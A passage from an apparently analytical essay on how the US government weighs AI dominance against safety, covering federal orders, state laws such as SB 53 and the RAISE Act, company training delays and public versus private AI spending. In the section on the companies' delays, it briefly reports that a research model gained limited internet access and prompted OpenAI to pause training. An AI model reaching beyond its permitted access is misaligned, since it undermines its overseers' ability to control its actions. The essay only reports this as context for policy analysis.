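The Trump administration's domestic policy also gives great weight to staying ahead in AI. In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump says AI could create entirely new industries and reshape "the global balance of power", and he calls unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* notes that the plan describes winning the race as both a security and an economic imperative. The plan does not rank the two because it assumes the same policies serve both.

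The plan tells federal agencies to find and remove regulations that hold AI back. It also recommends that they consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send federal AI funding. But it calls for the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI. The testing and research give officials information and do little to slow companies down.

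The administration kept to this approach in 2026. In February, Kratsios recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity". In May, Trump postponed the order on voluntary safety reviews. In June, he signed an order on AI and cyber defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents that order as a way to protect infrastructure and keep the United States in first place.

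According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), he also signed a memorandum that month ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but to ensure that their systems are robust and controllable. So the administration does accept safety requirements when a failure would weaken its own forces. A government that puts power first has good reason to do this, because an army gains little from a weapon it cannot control.

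Trump's statements about wider safety rules changed during the autumn. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, according to Reuters, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he endorsed minimum guardrails in the NBC interview. But the same day he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

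China's power did not change much in those ten weeks, but American politics did. Public concern about AI had grown after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and the Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections. Trump may also have changed his mind about the danger. Either explanation is compatible with a concern for relative power, since Trump accepted guardrails only on condition that China did not get far ahead.

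Even so, resistance to regulation does not show that a government puts survival first, because a government that wanted only economic growth would resist the same rules. Security requirements are a better test. Forcing companies to guard their models against Chinese spies would cost money and slow research, but it would help the United States keep its lead. A government that puts survival first should therefore impose strict security requirements even while it rejects other safety rules. The administration has so far imposed nothing like nuclear secrecy, which suggests that it either does not expect a decisive advantage soon or is unwilling to burden its companies.

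### The state laws

Some American states have adopted safety rules that the federal government has avoided. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

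None of these requirements would slow the companies much. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of even the smallest company the law covers. A government could accept such rules without giving up much of its lead, so accepting them does not show whether it would accept a rule that required companies to stop training.

The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to limit state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

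The Senate vote is hard to explain if fear of China determines American AI policy. Supporters of the proposal had argued that differing state laws would help China, but nearly every senator voted against the proposal. Many wanted to protect children, artists or the authority of their states. Some may also have judged that the state laws made no difference to the balance of power.

The behavior of US state governments is a poor test of realism. California is not responsible for its own defense against China, and it would bear much of the harm from an accident at a local AI company, so realists can reasonably expect it to care less about relative power than Washington does. But Washington has the constitutional authority to override many state laws and has not used it. This is some evidence against the view that it sees every restriction on AI companies as a threat to national survival.

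### The companies' own delays

The clearest examples of anyone slowing down in 2026 came from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI act as people intend).

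Both were company decisions, so they are not evidence that the American government ranks safety above its lead. The companies had their own reasons to be careful. An accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead Congress to pass stricter laws. Some of their staff were also resigning over safety.

The delays were also small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Other companies kept working, and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments.

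The government's response is more relevant to how it ranks its goals. If officials thought a few weeks could decide whether the United States survived as an independent power, they would have reason to demand that training resume. No such demand has become public. Officials may have thought the American lead was large enough, or that safer models would be more useful to the armed forces. But their apparent calm suggests they do not see every week as vital.

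### Who pays for American AI

In wartime and during the Cold War, the US government paid for its most urgent technical projects itself. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Deborah Stine (2009) of the Congressional Research Service found that the atomic bomb project and the Moon landing programme each took about 0.4% of American output in their most expensive years.

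| Spending | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | | 0.4% |
| Federal non-defence AI research, fiscal year 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.01% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | 0.4% |
| Planned capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | about $500 billion | 1.6% |

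The three companies announced their plans to investors in early 2026. The $500 billion overstates private spending on AI in the United States because some of it will go to warehouses and to data centres abroad, but it also leaves out Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. It is about 30 times the two public figures combined, and much of the Pentagon's request is for drones and other vehicles, not for AI itself.

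Secret programmes do not appear in the table. But a hidden project on the scale of Apollo would need more than $120 billion a year today, while the US government spent about $106 billion on all its intelligence agencies in fiscal year 2024. A smaller project would be easier to hide.

Public spending does not match the government's language. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and in the order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* reports that officials then met representatives of 24 technology companies, which signed memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums normally do not require a company to deliver anything, whereas the Manhattan Project's companies worked under army control.

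The government has helped in cheaper ways. Trump says companies that build their own power plants for data centres can get approval in two or three weeks, according to Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*. Investors pay for the plants, and some of the surplus electricity goes to the public grid. Under the June memorandum, the armed forces are also to adapt commercial and open-source AI for their own use.

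China might come closer to spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If the state covered the full $295 billion cost of the data centre network in its draft plan, it would spend about 0.5% of Chinese output a year for three years.

### Does a state need to pay?

A realist can reply that governments do not need to pay for what investors already fund. The government had to pay for atomic bombs and trips to the Moon because nobody could sell them, whereas AI companies have paying customers. Suppose officials think national survival requires $600 billion of investment in AI this year, and private investors will provide $500 billion. A government that puts survival first needs to add only $100 billion. If investors will provide $700 billion, it does not need to add anything.

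This reply is persuasive, so total public spending is a poor measure of how much a government values its lead. But private investment does not cover everything a government would want in a race for survival. Investors fund products that earn money, and most of their data centres serve ordinary customers. They have less reason to protect those data centres from missiles, keep spare chip factories at home or reserve compute for the armed forces. If security came first, we would expect the government to pay for these measures.

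In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States, partly because private companies had found it cheaper to rely on Taiwan. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. These measures fit the realist prediction better than the small research budget does. But they also created jobs in politically important states. And $39 billion spread over five years is only about 0.03% of US output a year.

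The desire to control AI also gives a government reason to do more than rely on private investment. If officials expected one AI system to give its owner a decisive advantage, they would be unlikely to leave it with a private company that could sell access abroad, lose the model to spies or refuse military work. So far the Pentagon is mainly a customer of the leading AI companies. That arrangement makes sense if the government sees AI as a powerful general technology, but it is risky if the government expects superintelligence to decide the competition within a few years.

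A fall in private investment would be a much better test. Suppose investors lost confidence and cut their spending by $200 billion. If Congress replaced most of that with public money, it would spend about 0.6% of output, a larger share than the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, on work that investors no longer expected to be profitable.
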